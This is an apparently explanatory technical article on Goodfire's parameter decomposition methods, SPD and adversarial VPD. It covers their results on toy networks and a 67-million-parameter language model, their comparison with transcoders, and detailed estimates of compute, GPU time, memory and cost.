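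The identity matrix in the last two rows tests whether a method splits up something that has no parts. All the features pass through it, so a method that looks for features could cut it into five pieces, or 40 in the larger network. SPD used two and ten, the minimum for matrices of that rank. It did so with slots to spare. The small network had 20 slots per matrix, and a run name in Goodfire's *SPD paper report*, a log of the training runs, shows 200 for the 40-feature one. (Goodfire is the interpretability company that SPD's inventors joined after Apollo Research.)

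In the compressed-computation network, SPD found 100 subcomponents in the matrix leading into the neurons, one for each function. These subcomponents used the neurons in almost exactly the same proportions as the target model. Each input feature activated only its own subcomponent, whereas some APD components also had secondary functions. SPD decomposed the matrix leading out of the neurons into 50 subcomponents that were all active on every input. Together they make up the rank-50 block that APD had split incorrectly.

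This is a fairly easy test of the first matrix, because the network spreads its 100 features over 1,000 dimensions, and 100 independent directions in a space that large can be read off separately without error. It is harder to decompose a matrix whose input has more features than dimensions, and of the models here, only the superposition models test SPD on that case.

SPD also worked on the two-layer version and on a new three-layer network that computes 102 functions with 51 neurons. In both, it found subcomponents for each function in every layer, and the output matrices again formed one block, now spread across the layers. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents used the neurons slightly more strongly than the target model did. Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain this but suspected poor settings. Goodfire notes that in the three-layer network, many causal importances stayed slightly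 above zero when they should have reached it, though these had little influence on the masked passes.

### The compute these runs took

The three networks each have about 100,000 weights, so comparing them shows how depth affects compute. The totals below are estimates based on the published settings and the counting rule from the first section. They assume that all masked passes run in decomposed form, as in the pseudocode.

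| Network | Matrices | Slots per matrix | Steps | Forward and backward passes per step | FLOPs for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 2 | 100 | 30,000 | 4 and 3 | 5 × 10^14 |
| Two layers | 4 | 400 | 50,000 | 6 and 5 | 6 × 10^15 |
| Three layers | 6 | 500 | 200,000 | 8 and 7 | 6 × 10^16 |

On the one-layer network, SPD took about a twentieth of the compute of APD's attribution passes. The three-layer run took more than 100 times as much compute as the one-layer run. The extra passes account for a factor of only about two. Each masked pass also took about eight times as much compute because there were more slots, and the run had nearly seven times as many steps. Some of this compute was avoidable, since training converged at around 70,000 steps and the network needed only about 100 of the 500 slots per input matrix. But a researcher who does not know in advance how many steps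 and slots a run needs has to allow for some waste.

SPD may not have saved any compute on the two-layer network. An SPD step takes about 61 million FLOPs per input, half of what APD's attribution passes take, but SPD ran for 50,000 steps and APD for 10,000. On these small networks, SPD is better mainly because it is more accurate and easier to tune. Its compute savings matter far more for a language model, which has many more outputs.

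### Sensitivity to settings

SPD is most sensitive to β₃, the weight on the importance minimality loss. Bushnaq and colleagues varied it on the compressed-computation network. When it was too low, a single input feature activated many subcomponents in the first matrix. When it was too high, causal importances that should have been 1 fell well below it, and the reconstruction losses rose. SPD then split the output matrix into about 100 pieces, roughly one per feature, an error similar to APD's.

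If unimportant subcomponents had no effect on the output, and training had no noise or rounding error, any β₃ above zero would push their causal importances to zero without affecting the others. Real networks have some interference between mechanisms, so β₃ has to be large enough to overcome the noise but small enough to avoid suppressing the subcomponents the network needs. Across the toy experiments, β₃ ranged from 0.000005 to 0.003, a factor of 600, although p also differed between some of the experiments.

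Tuning SPD is still easier than tuning APD. The researcher does not have to guess k, and SPD can correct a subcomponent wrongly labelled unimportant, because a subcomponent with a causal importance of zero still gets a random mask. That mask is almost never exactly zero, so gradients reach the subcomponent on every input. The weights on both reconstruction losses also stayed at 1 in all the experiments, which left fewer settings to search over.

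*Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, Goodfire's post announcing the method, acknowledges that SPD "still exhibits non-trivial sensitivity" to its settings. It describes the compute SPD requires as "nontrivial", though possibly competitive with that of sparse autoencoders and related methods. The results on the two- and three-layer networks also depended on the random seed, and a researcher may need several runs to get one good decomposition.

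For networks with unknown mechanisms, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest several checks on β₃. The masked model should perform almost as well as the original, with no more error than interference between mechanisms could plausibly cause. At least some causal importances should reach 1 on most inputs. Researchers can also insert a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix in a language model, and see whether SPD recovers it as one block. Each check requires a trained decomposition, so testing each value of β₃ takes a separate training run.

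## Adversarial decomposition of a 67-million-parameter language model

SPD had recovered known mechanisms in networks of about 100,000 weights, but when its inventors tried it on language models, they ran into several problems that the toy models had not revealed. They responded with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which keeps SPD's random masks and adds a search for the masks that do the most damage. Bushnaq and colleagues published it in May 2026, together with the first parameter decompositions of whole language models. The smaller model has two layers and was trained on the SimpleStories dataset. The main one has four layers and 67 million parameters, and the researchers trained it themselves on part of the Pile, a large public text collection.

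Each layer has six weight matrices. Four belong to attention. The query and key matrices determine how strongly each token attends to earlier ones, and the value and output matrices determine what information it receives from them. The other two matrices make up the layer's MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. The first widens the token's activations from 768 numbers to 3,072, and the second narrows them back to 768. VPD decomposes all 24 matrices but not the table that turns tokens into vectors.

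| Matrix | Shape | Slots per matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 768 × 768 | 512 |
| Value and output | 768 × 768 | 1,024 |
| MLP, widening | 768 × 3,072 | 3,072 |
| MLP, narrowing | 3,072 × 768 | 3,584 |

Each query or key matrix has 512 slots for subcomponents, so their sum can have rank 512 at most, while the original matrix can have rank 768. The delta component is the difference between the original matrix and this sum. VPD always gives it a causal importance of zero, so the masks can remove any share of it. A penalty on its squared entries keeps it small.

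### Why random masks were not enough

A decomposition can have a small average loss over random masks but large errors on rare ones. Bushnaq and colleagues found this in language model decompositions trained only on random masks, where some permitted masks made the reconstruction worse than random.

The target model's cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log-probability it gives the correct next token, is 2.71. For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of ln 50,277, or about 10.8. If the target model's probabilities are well calibrated, the KL divergence between its predictions and a uniform guess is about 8.1.

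Random masks also miss a much simpler case, in which all the unimportant subcomponents are off. In the finished decomposition, about 9,800 live subcomponents are unimportant at a typical position. Their random masks average one half, with a standard deviation of only

√(1/12) / √9,800 ≈ 0.003.

The average therefore stays within 0.01 of one half in nearly every draw. Training on random masks alone always leaves the unimportant subcomponents about half on, and the decomposition can come to depend on that.

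A control run fits this explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second decomposition with the same settings but without the adversarial loss. It did much worse than the main decomposition when the r in the mask formula was small, so that unimportant subcomponents were almost fully off.

### Searching for damaging masks

VPD's inventors call r the source of a mask. In the adversarial loss, an optimiser chooses the sources to make the reconstruction as bad as possible:

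L_adversarial = max over r of D(f(x, W′_r), f(x, W)), averaged over the batch.

The optimiser cannot find this maximum exactly, so it uses gradient ascent to get close. It runs the masked model forward on a batch, then runs a backward pass to compute how much a small change in each source would change the loss. It then moves each source a small step in the direction that raises the loss and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Because of the mask formula, the search cannot affect a subcomponent with a causal importance of 1.

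The earlier example of 100 unimportant subcomponents, half of which shift an output upwards and half downwards, shows why this works better than random draws. If the total starts slightly above zero, the gradient is positive for the 50 upward subcomponents and negative for the other 50. One backward pass gives the right direction for all 100 sources, so the optimiser reaches the worst case without trying combinations.

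VPD used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01, which moves a source by roughly 0.01 per update as long as its gradient keeps the same sign. A source that starts at 0.5 therefore needs about 50 updates to reach 0 or 1. Each update takes a forward and a backward pass, so running 50 in every training step would be far too slow.

VPD makes three updates per training step, which can move a source by only about 0.03. It therefore starts each step's search from the sources left by the previous step. A source can then move from 0.5 to the end of its range in about 17 training steps. Adversarial training in other fields uses similar shortcuts.

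The adversarial loss takes three forward and three backward passes per step. The gradients from the first two backward passes update only the sources. The gradients from the third update the sources to raise the loss, and also update the subcomponents and the causal importance network to lower it, so the third source update needs no extra passes.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe persistent sources as efficient "but not principled". The sources might get stuck in a local maximum during training, where no small change does more damage, and the adversarial loss would then stop being useful. To check for this, they evaluate the decomposition using fresh sources for each batch and updating them more times. As a rule of thumb, they set the number of updates times the learning rate to about 2, which is enough for a source to cross its whole range twice.

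### How free the search should be

An unrestricted search would reject decompositions that most researchers would consider correct. It would keep all the unused circuits whose slight noise points in the same direction and remove the others, so that the noise no longer cancels out.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a mask should be judged by its behavior over many inputs. For example, someone might try to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing the subcomponents that are important only on biology texts. The edited model should behave as before on everything else. The mask would be unlikely to line up with the noise on an unrelated text, and if it did, it would spoil the output on that text alone. A systematic fault in the decomposition, however, could spoil the edited model's output on many unrelated texts.

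Bushnaq and colleagues therefore want the search to find masks that do damage across texts. Ideally, one set of sources would serve for the whole dataset, but they thought this would take too much compute for training. In training, every subcomponent has its own source at each of the 512 token positions in each of the 64 places in the batch, which makes about 1.3 billion sources. This setup is given in the description of the training loss, the training recipe and the list of settings. Their explanation of the search is easy to misread because it first describes using the same sources for every text in a batch, which is true only in evaluation.

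So the training search could in principle tune its masks to the noise in a single text, but it makes only three updates before a different text takes that place in the batch and starts from the same sources. The damage that builds up over many steps probably carries over from one text to the next.

The search may also be too strict because it can set the masks of two subcomponents separately even when they belong to one mechanism and a researcher would switch them on and off together. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know whether this causes substantial problems. VPD groups subcomponents after training, and grouping them during training would avoid this separate masking.

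### Fewer passes for the random masks

SPD's layer-wise loss needs a separate pass for every matrix. VPD replaces it with subset routing. For each token position in each text, VPD draws a random number from 1 to 24, picks that many matrices at random, and masks only those. A single pass then covers the whole range from one masked matrix to all 24.

If every count of masked matrices from 1 to 24 is equally likely, about 1,365 of the 32,768 positions in a batch have exactly one masked matrix, and another 1,365 have all 24 masked. Each matrix is the only masked one at about 57 positions. Masking a single matrix at a position differs slightly from the layer-wise loss, because attention can carry over errors from other positions in the same text, where other matrices are masked. The sampling also produces many combinations that SPD's two losses don't include, such as five masked matrices out of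 24.

VPD draws one set of random masks per step, since drawing more made little difference to training. It also uses subset routing in the adversarial loss. Altogether, a step runs the target model forward once. The causal importance network runs forward and backward once, and so does the masked model with random masks. With adversarial masks, the masked model runs forward and backward three times.

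Excluding the causal importance network, this comes to five forward and four backward passes, compared with 26 and 25 for SPD on the same 24 matrices. Subset routing saves more compute than the search adds.

The two reconstruction losses have equal weight. Random masks remain useful because they keep training from stalling early and from improving the worst case at the expense of the average case.

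### One network for all causal importances

In place of SPD's tiny separate causal importance networks, VPD uses one large transformer to predict the causal importances of all 38,912 subcomponents together.

At each token position, the transformer takes as input the activations that enter all 24 matrices of the target model, 27,648 numbers in total. The target model has already computed these by running on the text. The transformer compresses them to 2,048 numbers, processes them through eight layers, and outputs one value per subcomponent, which VPD clips to between 0 and 1.

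Unlike the target model, this transformer can use later tokens as well as earlier ones. This helps because a key or value subcomponent at one token may matter only if a later token attends to it. Based on its published dimensions, the transformer has about 540 million weights, 19 times as many as the matrices it helps decompose. Bushnaq and colleagues still consider it a relatively simple design for the task and suspect that other architectures would predict more accurately.

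VPD also corrects a mistake in SPD. SPD let causal importances fall slightly below zero, which made some masks negative. VPD instead keeps these values at zero and passes back only a small gradient. This largely removes the false splitting that SPD showed on a toy model when the weight on its importance minimality loss was too high.

### Keeping subcomponents few and simple

The importance minimality loss sums |g|^p as before, but p now falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. At p = 2, a causal importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the loss, and training is easier. At p = 0.4, it adds about 0.4, so the loss pushes small values strongly toward zero late in the run.

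This loss does not separate two unrelated mechanisms that happen to fit into a single rank-one piece. If the network never needs both at once, splitting the piece leaves the total importance the same. VPD therefore adds a frequency minimality loss:

L_frequency = (1/n) × Σ_c s_c × log₂(1 + s_c)

Here n is the number of token positions in the batch, and s_c is the sum of |g|^p for subcomponent c over those positions. A subcomponent that is fully important at 16,384 positions adds about 16,384 × 14 ≈ 229,000 to the sum over subcomponents. Two subcomponents that are each fully important at 8,192 positions together add about 2 × 8,192 × 13 ≈ 213,000, or 7% less. Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this formula largely by trial and error. They still saw signs that some subcomponents were used in two unrelated computations, depending on whether their inner activation was positive or negative.

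### What the decomposition contains

Of the 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 were still alive at the end of training, meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. The layers differ considerably:

| Layer | Live subcomponents | Average number in use per position (L0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Whole model | 9,972 | 205.0 |

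Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with half, one, two and four times the original number of slots to check whether this changes the number of live subcomponents. Every run ended with 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents that activate at least once per million tokens, which is a slightly different count of live subcomponents. L0 and reconstruction also stayed about the same, so half the slots would have been enough for this model.

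Many subcomponents have a recognisable role. In layer 1, one key subcomponent responds to the word "it", and a value subcomponent responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". In a test of how coherent these roles are, a language model was shown several texts that activated a subcomponent and one that did not, and had to identify the one that did not. When causal importances below 0.1 were filtered out, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as the units of standard transcoders, an activation-based method.

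Each layer has six attention heads, and VPD found computations spread over several of them. In layer 1, a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent together direct attention to recent tokens in more than one head. The model uses them at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions. In the LessWrong discussion of the work, Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that VPD would struggle to separate circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token.

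The subcomponents also allow direct edits to the model. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the U vector of one subcomponent so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face, a demonstration they describe as cherry-picked. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects. Fine-tuning on ten examples had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text but more across the dataset.

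### How well it reproduces the model

The table gives the target model's cross-entropy loss on new text when subcomponents replace all 24 matrices, without the delta components. The last column shows the share of its original training that the target model needed to reach the same loss. For example, 12% means that the masked model predicts text as well as the target model did after 12% of its training.

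| Masks | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Causal importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping about 205 subcomponents per position and removing the rest raises the loss by 0.23, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about a fifth. The recovered share of compute looks much worse because loss usually falls slowly late in training, so a small gap in loss corresponds to a large share of the run. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder with 16 million units recovered 10% of the compute when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. They add that this comparison assumes training was about equally compute-efficient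 for both models.

Bushnaq and colleagues report that reconstruction in the rows that keep only the important subcomponents becomes almost perfect when the training loss includes those masks. They left the masks out because a decomposition can score well on fixed masks like these without capturing how the target model computes its output.

One case study shows how misleading fixed masks can be. Given the text "< u , v", the target model assigns a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket. The researchers looked for a small set of subcomponents that would still produce this prediction. With the causal importances as masks, 14 subcomponents were enough, but this set failed completely under adversarial masks. For the similar prediction after "< u", a search with adversarial masks kept 162 subcomponents.

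### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder is a wide layer trained to imitate one of a network's MLPs while using only a few of its units on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer transcoders and with cross-layer transcoders, in which each unit can also contribute to later layers. They replaced all four of the target model's MLPs at once and measured how much the loss rose.

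VPD gave a smaller rise in loss than standard transcoders, which are trained to reproduce activations, for the same number of active units. This held under three ways of counting, including the total number of active parameters. However, VPD had an advantage in this comparison because it trains directly on the model's final output. It also trained on about 26 times as many tokens as each transcoder.

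The researchers also trained transcoders on the final output, in two versions. Each transcoder receives the original model's activations in the clean version, and activations containing the errors of earlier transcoders in the error-propagating version. The table shows the rise in loss under each type of evaluation.

| Method | Clean evaluation | Error-propagating evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, clean training | as low as 0.18 | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
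| Per-layer transcoders, error-propagating training | about 1.6 to 2.2 | as low as 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders now match or beat VPD under the conditions they trained for, but do far worse under the other conditions. Bushnaq and colleagues infer that these transcoders learn to compensate for one another's errors and so no longer imitate individual MLPs. They see VPD's somewhat higher loss as a consequence of staying faithful to the original computation. The results support the claim that VPD is more stable, but not that it reconstructs the output better with the same number of parts, since that advantage disappeared once both methods had the same training objective.

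### Robustness and the need for more compute

The adversarial evaluation gives much worse results. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for damaging masks on a batch of 128 texts of 512 tokens each, using the same sources for every text.

| Updates in the search | KL divergence from the target model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

After 20 updates, the masked model still writes text that makes some sense. By 160 updates, the divergence is about three times that of a uniform guess, so the masked model is confidently predicting the wrong tokens. The adversarial loss has therefore made the damaging masks harder to find, but it has not eliminated the failure that led to VPD.

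Some of this fragility may be harmless noise from unused circuits. That is less likely here than in a search on single texts, because one set of sources had to work for 128 texts, but a long search could still fit the peculiarities of one batch. Applying the masks it finds to new texts would show how much of the damage is systematic. Bushnaq and colleagues do not expect or want complete robustness, but they suspect that substantially more robustness is achievable.

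Using more compute in training might help a decomposition withstand longer searches. Each additional update of the sources takes another forward and backward pass through the masked model. Increasing the updates per training step from three to 20 would raise the number of masked passes from four of each kind to 21, about five times as many. With 320 updates, there would be about 80 times as many. Increases this large would be needed if a decomposition could only withstand searches as long as those it trained against. Smaller increases may be enough, because persistent sources receive updates throughout the run and a more effective search could need fewer passes.

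The final losses are some evidence that the training search is too weak. The persistent sources produced a KL divergence of 0.57, while a fresh search during evaluation produced 0.93. Random masks produced 0.24. Part of the gap between the two searches may come from subset routing, which leaves some matrices intact during training.

Compute may not be the only limit. Labelling more subcomponents as important makes any decomposition more robust, because the search cannot alter those. In the extreme case, every subcomponent has a causal importance of 1 and the output never changes, but the decomposition explains nothing, so more robustness is an improvement only if L0 stays low. If 205 subcomponents per position are too few to account for what the model does, a longer search in training would raise L0 instead of finding better subcomponents.

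Bushnaq and colleagues suggest judging robustness by the ablations that people would perform when studying or editing a model. By that standard, the present decomposition may already be good enough for some purposes. Robustness was originally required so that explanations of single inputs could be combined into an account of the whole network, and it is unclear whether this decomposition is robust enough for that. Achieving that robustness probably requires either more compute or a better search, even for a model of this size.

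Repeated runs add to the compute. The weight on the importance minimality loss and the two learning rates, one for the decomposition and one for the sources, usually need the most tuning on a new model. Results also vary with the random seed. Across five runs, the average cosine similarity between a subcomponent's U vector and its closest match in another run was 0.48, compared with 0.13 before training. Standard per-layer transcoders reached 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, since a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

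## What the 67-million-parameter decomposition cost

The main VPD run took about 10^20 FLOPs, roughly four times the compute used to train the language model it decomposed. This is still small in absolute terms, at around 70 hours on a single Nvidia H100 GPU. These figures, and the compute, memory and GPU-time totals below, are estimates rather than published measurements. They come from applying the counting rule in the first section to the settings that Bushnaq and colleagues list for the run.

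### What the run trained

The 24 matrices that VPD decomposes hold 28.3 million weights. Their subcomponents hold 121 million numbers, because each slot stores a U and a V vector even if the final decomposition doesn't use that slot.

| Matrices, all four layers | Original weights | Numbers in subcomponents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 4.7 million | 6.3 million | 1.3 |
| Value and output | 4.7 million | 12.6 million | 2.7 |
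| MLP, widening | 9.4 million | 47.2 million | 5.0 |
| MLP, narrowing | 9.4 million | 55.1 million | 5.8 |
| Total | 28.3 million | 121.1 million | 4.3 |

The MLP matrices account for 84% of the numbers in subcomponents. They have more slots than the attention matrices, and each of their subcomponents has 3,840 numbers instead of 1,536.

The causal importance network is much larger than either the target model or the subcomponents. Ignoring a few small bias terms, it contains

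- 27,648 × 2,048 ≈ 56.6 million weights to compress the target model's activations;
- 8 × (4 × 2,048² + 2 × 2,048 × 8,192) ≈ 402.7 million weights in its eight layers;
- 2,048 × 38,912 ≈ 79.7 million weights to produce one value per slot.

The total is 539 million. Together with the subcomponents, the run trained 660 million numbers to explain 28 million.

### Compute per token

A forward pass through the target model takes about 140 million FLOPs per token. More than half of this, 77 million, goes to the final conversion into scores for the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary. The 24 matrices take 57 million and attention takes 6 million.

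In the masked model, the matrices take 242 million FLOPs instead of 57 million, an increase by a factor of 4.3, but the other two items stay the same. A masked forward pass therefore takes 326 million FLOPs, 2.3 times as many as an ordinary pass.

| Part of the step | FLOPs per forward pass | Passes | Total per token | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.14 billion | 1 forward | 0.14 billion | 2% |
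| Causal importance network | 1.11 billion | 1 forward, 1 backward | 3.33 billion | 45% |
| Masked model, random masks | 0.33 billion | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.98 billion | 13% |
| Masked model, adversarial masks | 0.33 billion | 3 forward, 3 backward | 2.93 billion | 40% |
| Total | | | 7.38 billion | 100% |

The causal importance network runs only once per step but takes nearly as much compute as all the masked passes together. The search for damaging masks adds about two thirds to the 4.45 billion FLOPs per token that a step would take without the adversarial loss.

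Computing next-token scores in the masked passes accounts for 12.6% of the total compute. This share is high because the vocabulary is large relative to the rest of this small network.

Two other parts of the run add little to the total compute. Before the main training, 400 warm-up steps fit the subcomponents to the original matrices without running the network. During the main training, the penalty on the delta components requires multiplying out all the U and V vectors at every step, which takes about 0.4 trillion of the step's 242 trillion FLOPs.

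### The total and the ratio to pretraining

The run had 400,000 steps, each on 64 sequences of 512 tokens:

400,000 × 64 × 512 ≈ 13.1 billion tokens

13.1 billion × 7.38 billion ≈ 9.7 × 10^19 FLOPs.

The target model had trained for 100,000 steps on 1,024 sequences of the same length, or 52.4 billion tokens. A forward and a backward pass take about 0.42 billion FLOPs per token, which gives 2.2 × 10^19 FLOPs for pretraining. The decomposition took about 4.4 times as much compute as pretraining, because it used 17.6 times as much per token on a quarter as many tokens.

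The ratio of 4.4 is low partly because the target model trained on nearly 800 tokens per parameter, which is unusually many. A common rule of thumb for compute-efficient training is about 20. At that level, pretraining would have taken only about 5.6 × 10^17 FLOPs, and the same decomposition would have taken about 170 times as much compute. The per-token figure is a better guide to the method's overhead because it does not depend on how long the target model trained.

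Nobody has shown how many tokens a decomposition of this model needs. Testing a shorter run means starting again with a compressed schedule rather than stopping the published run early, because the published schedule was set for a fixed length. Halfway through that run, the exponent p in the importance minimality loss is still 1.2, so the loss pushes small causal importances towards zero much less strongly than at the end.

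### How far the count could be off

The count omits the multiplications by the delta components. Including them in all the masked passes would add at most 0.68 billion FLOPs per token, or 9%.

The simple count also includes unnecessary gradients, such as those for the U and V vectors in the first two adversarial passes. The frozen table that produces the next-token scores needs no gradients in any pass, and neither do the inputs to the causal importance network. Skipping all of these would save about 0.9 billion FLOPs per token. The two corrections nearly cancel, so the total is within a few percent of the simple count.

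Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate that their decomposition of the same model, restricted to CSS code, took about 7% of the FLOPs of the VPD run. Applying the counting rule to their settings gives 6.7 × 10^18 FLOPs, which is 7.0% of the 9.7 × 10^19 total above. This assumes three mask updates per step, as in VPD, because their list of settings omits the number. With one update, the result would be 5%. The agreement suggests that the total above is close to theirs, although both are estimates that depend on the same counting rule.

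### GPU time

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Programs never reach this peak, because the processor also spends time moving data and waiting. At 40% of the peak, which is a reasonable figure for a well-tuned training run, the decomposition would take

9.7 × 10^19 ÷ (4 × 10^14) ≈ 242,000 seconds, or 67 hours.

Eight such GPUs could finish the run in under nine hours if splitting the work added no overhead. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $200. Pretraining the target model would take about 15 hours at the same rate.

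Actual utilisation may well have been lower, because the target model's matrices are small and every masked pass has to read and write a mask for each of 38,912 subcomponents at each token. At 10% of the peak, the run would take 269 GPU-hours and cost about $800. Calculations would also be slower if the decomposition used 32-bit numbers. Bushnaq and colleagues trained the target model partly in a 16-bit format but do not list the format for the decomposition.

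The list of training settings doesn't include the GPU type or the running time. Goodfire's *SPD*, the code repository that preceded VPD's release, documents how to split a training run over several GPUs. Its training examples use four GPUs, and an example of collecting statistics about a finished decomposition uses 24. These examples don't show what hardware the main run used.

Money was therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to decomposing this model once. The low cost is also consistent with Bushnaq and colleagues' view that the approach is "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". However, decomposition at four times the cost of pretraining is affordable only when pretraining is cheap, and training a large language model can cost many millions of dollars.

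### Memory

The search for damaging masks takes more memory than the networks being trained. It uses 1.28 billion sources, one per slot at every token position in the batch. With Adam's running averages, that makes 3.8 billion values, which take 15.3 GB at four bytes each. The subcomponents and the causal importance network take 7.9 GB, including their own running averages.

| Item | Values | Memory at four bytes per value |
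|---|---|---|
| Target model | 67 million | 0.3 GB |
| Subcomponents and causal importance network | 660 million | 2.6 GB |
| Adam's averages for these | 1.32 billion | 5.3 GB |
| Adversarial sources | 1.28 billion | 5.1 GB |
| Adam's averages for the sources | 2.55 billion | 10.2 GB |
| Causal importances for one batch | 1.28 billion | 5.1 GB |
| Next-token scores from one pass | 1.65 billion | 6.6 GB |

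The items in the table add up to about 35 GB. Gradients for the sources and the trained networks add another 7.7 GB. The backward passes also need intermediate results from the forward passes, including the inner activation and mask of every subcomponent at every token. Each of these sets takes another 5.1 GB if stored in full. The whole batch might not fit on a GPU with 80 GB of memory, although storing some values in 16 bits would help.

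Processing the batch in smaller pieces reduces the memory for causal importances, scores and intermediate results, but not for the sources, because they persist from one step to the next. Splitting the batch over several GPUs reduces the memory each GPU needs for the sources, because each source belongs to one place in the batch and can stay on the GPU that handles it. On eight GPUs, the sources and their averages would take about 1.9 GB each.

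Sharing the sources among all the sequences in a batch, while keeping them separate for each token position, would leave 20 million sources, which would take 0.24 GB of memory with their averages. Compute would stay almost the same, because the masked model would still have to process every sequence, and the sources account for only about 0.02% of the FLOPs in a step even in the published setup.

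### What different settings would have cost

The table applies the same count to variants of the run, with the number of tokens unchanged. Only the first row and the runs with half the slots or no adversarial loss correspond to decompositions that Bushnaq and colleagues report.

| Variant | FLOPs per token | Relative to the main run |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 7.4 billion | 1.0 |
| No adversarial loss | 4.5 billion | 0.60 |
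| 9,972 slots | 4.9 billion | 0.66 |
| Half the slots | 5.7 billion | 0.77 |
| Two layers in the causal importance network | 5.5 billion | 0.74 |
| Layer-wise loss, other matrices in original form | 18.0 billion | 2.4 |
| Layer-wise loss, all matrices in decomposed form | 30.8 billion | 4.2 |
| 20 source updates per step | 24.0 billion | 3.2 |
| 320 source updates per step | 317 billion | 43 |

Keeping only enough slots for the 9,972 subcomponents that were alive at the end would remove about three quarters of the slots but only a third of the compute, because most of the causal importance network would remain and the next-token scores would still have to be computed. This assumes the live subcomponents are spread over the matrix types in the same proportions as the slots. Memory for the sources would fall by three quarters.

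Nobody could have planned this saving exactly, because the number of live subcomponents is only known after a run. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend allocating too many slots when in doubt, and find that training works best with up to about twice as many as the decomposition needs. The main run had 3.9 times as many slots as live subcomponents. An exploratory run can reveal the right number, since the average causal importances usually show a sharp gap between live and dead subcomponents, but that run also takes compute. Their later tests with different numbers of slots showed that starting with half the slots would have been safe for this model. Doing so would have saved 23%.

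The recommended depth for the causal importance network is between half and twice that of the target model, which allows two to eight layers here. The main run used eight. With two layers and half the slots, the run would take about half the compute. Bushnaq and colleagues have studied the depth less closely than some other settings, so it is unclear how much accuracy this change would lose. Less accurate causal importances could also make the decomposition less robust, which would offset some of the benefit.

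SPD's layer-wise loss would have multiplied the run's compute by 2.4, even with the unmasked matrices in their original form. Subset routing avoids this increase. On average it masks 12.5 of the 24 matrices at each position, so almost half of the multiplications in decomposed form only need to reproduce the original matrix. Using the original matrix at those positions would save about 14% of the run's compute, but the code would have to sort the positions separately for each matrix, and the time this takes could cancel out the gain.

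Longer searches would increase the compute far more than any other change. Training with 320 source updates per step would take about 4 × 10^21 FLOPs, or 2,900 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation, which is 43 times the compute of the main run. Testing a finished decomposition with a search of that length takes only about 2 × 10^16 FLOPs, because it involves one batch of 128 texts. That is as much compute as 85 ordinary training steps, and less than a minute of GPU time. The test exposed a failure, with a KL divergence of 40. For comparison, Goodfire gives a divergence of about 67 for a model with all the decomposed matrices set to zero.

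### The other runs in the study

The main run was only part of the compute that the study needed. Bushnaq and colleagues also trained

- five decompositions with different random seeds and otherwise identical settings;
- three with half, two and four times as many slots;
- one without the adversarial loss;
- one with an additional loss on the activations inside the network.

If all these runs had the same number of steps and batch size as the main run, the study took about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOPs, twelve times the main run's compute. That is about 820 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. The five seeds together would account for the most compute, followed by the decomposition with four times as many slots, which would take 2.4 times as much as the main run.

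This total excludes the two-layer SimpleStories model and any tuning runs, which could be numerous. It also excludes the work of interpreting the result. The researchers had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write labels for 10,000 subcomponents, each based on up to 30 text examples.

### Comparison with transcoders

Each transcoder run in the study used 500 million tokens, compared with 13.1 billion for VPD. The transcoders also need much less compute per token, because a step with the standard training loss requires only the target model's activations and a forward and backward pass through the transcoders.

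The estimates below are for a set of transcoders covering all four MLPs. They count every unit as if it were active, which overstates the compute somewhat because only a few units are active on each token. The dictionary size is the number of units per layer.

| Transcoders | Numbers trained | FLOPs for the run | VPD's compute relative to this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer, about 4,000 units | 25 million | 1.1 × 10^17 | 900 times |
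| Per-layer, about 32,000 units | 201 million | 6.4 × 10^17 | 150 times |
| Cross-layer, about 4,000 units | 44 million | 1.6 × 10^17 | 590 times |
| Cross-layer, about 32,000 units | 352 million | 1.1 × 10^18 | 90 times |

The main VPD run used about 900 times as much compute as the smallest transcoders because it used 26 times as many tokens and about 35 times as much compute per token. Bushnaq and colleagues trained each of the four types with four limits on the number of active units. All 16 runs together would take about a twelfth of the compute of the main VPD run.

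Part of the gap exists because VPD also decomposes the attention matrices, which these transcoders leave untouched. The MLPs contain two thirds of the weights that VPD decomposes. Transcoders that train on the model's final output, as VPD does, also need forward and backward passes through the rest of the network, which raises the smallest per-layer run to about 3 × 10^17 FLOPs. VPD still took about 320 times as much compute.

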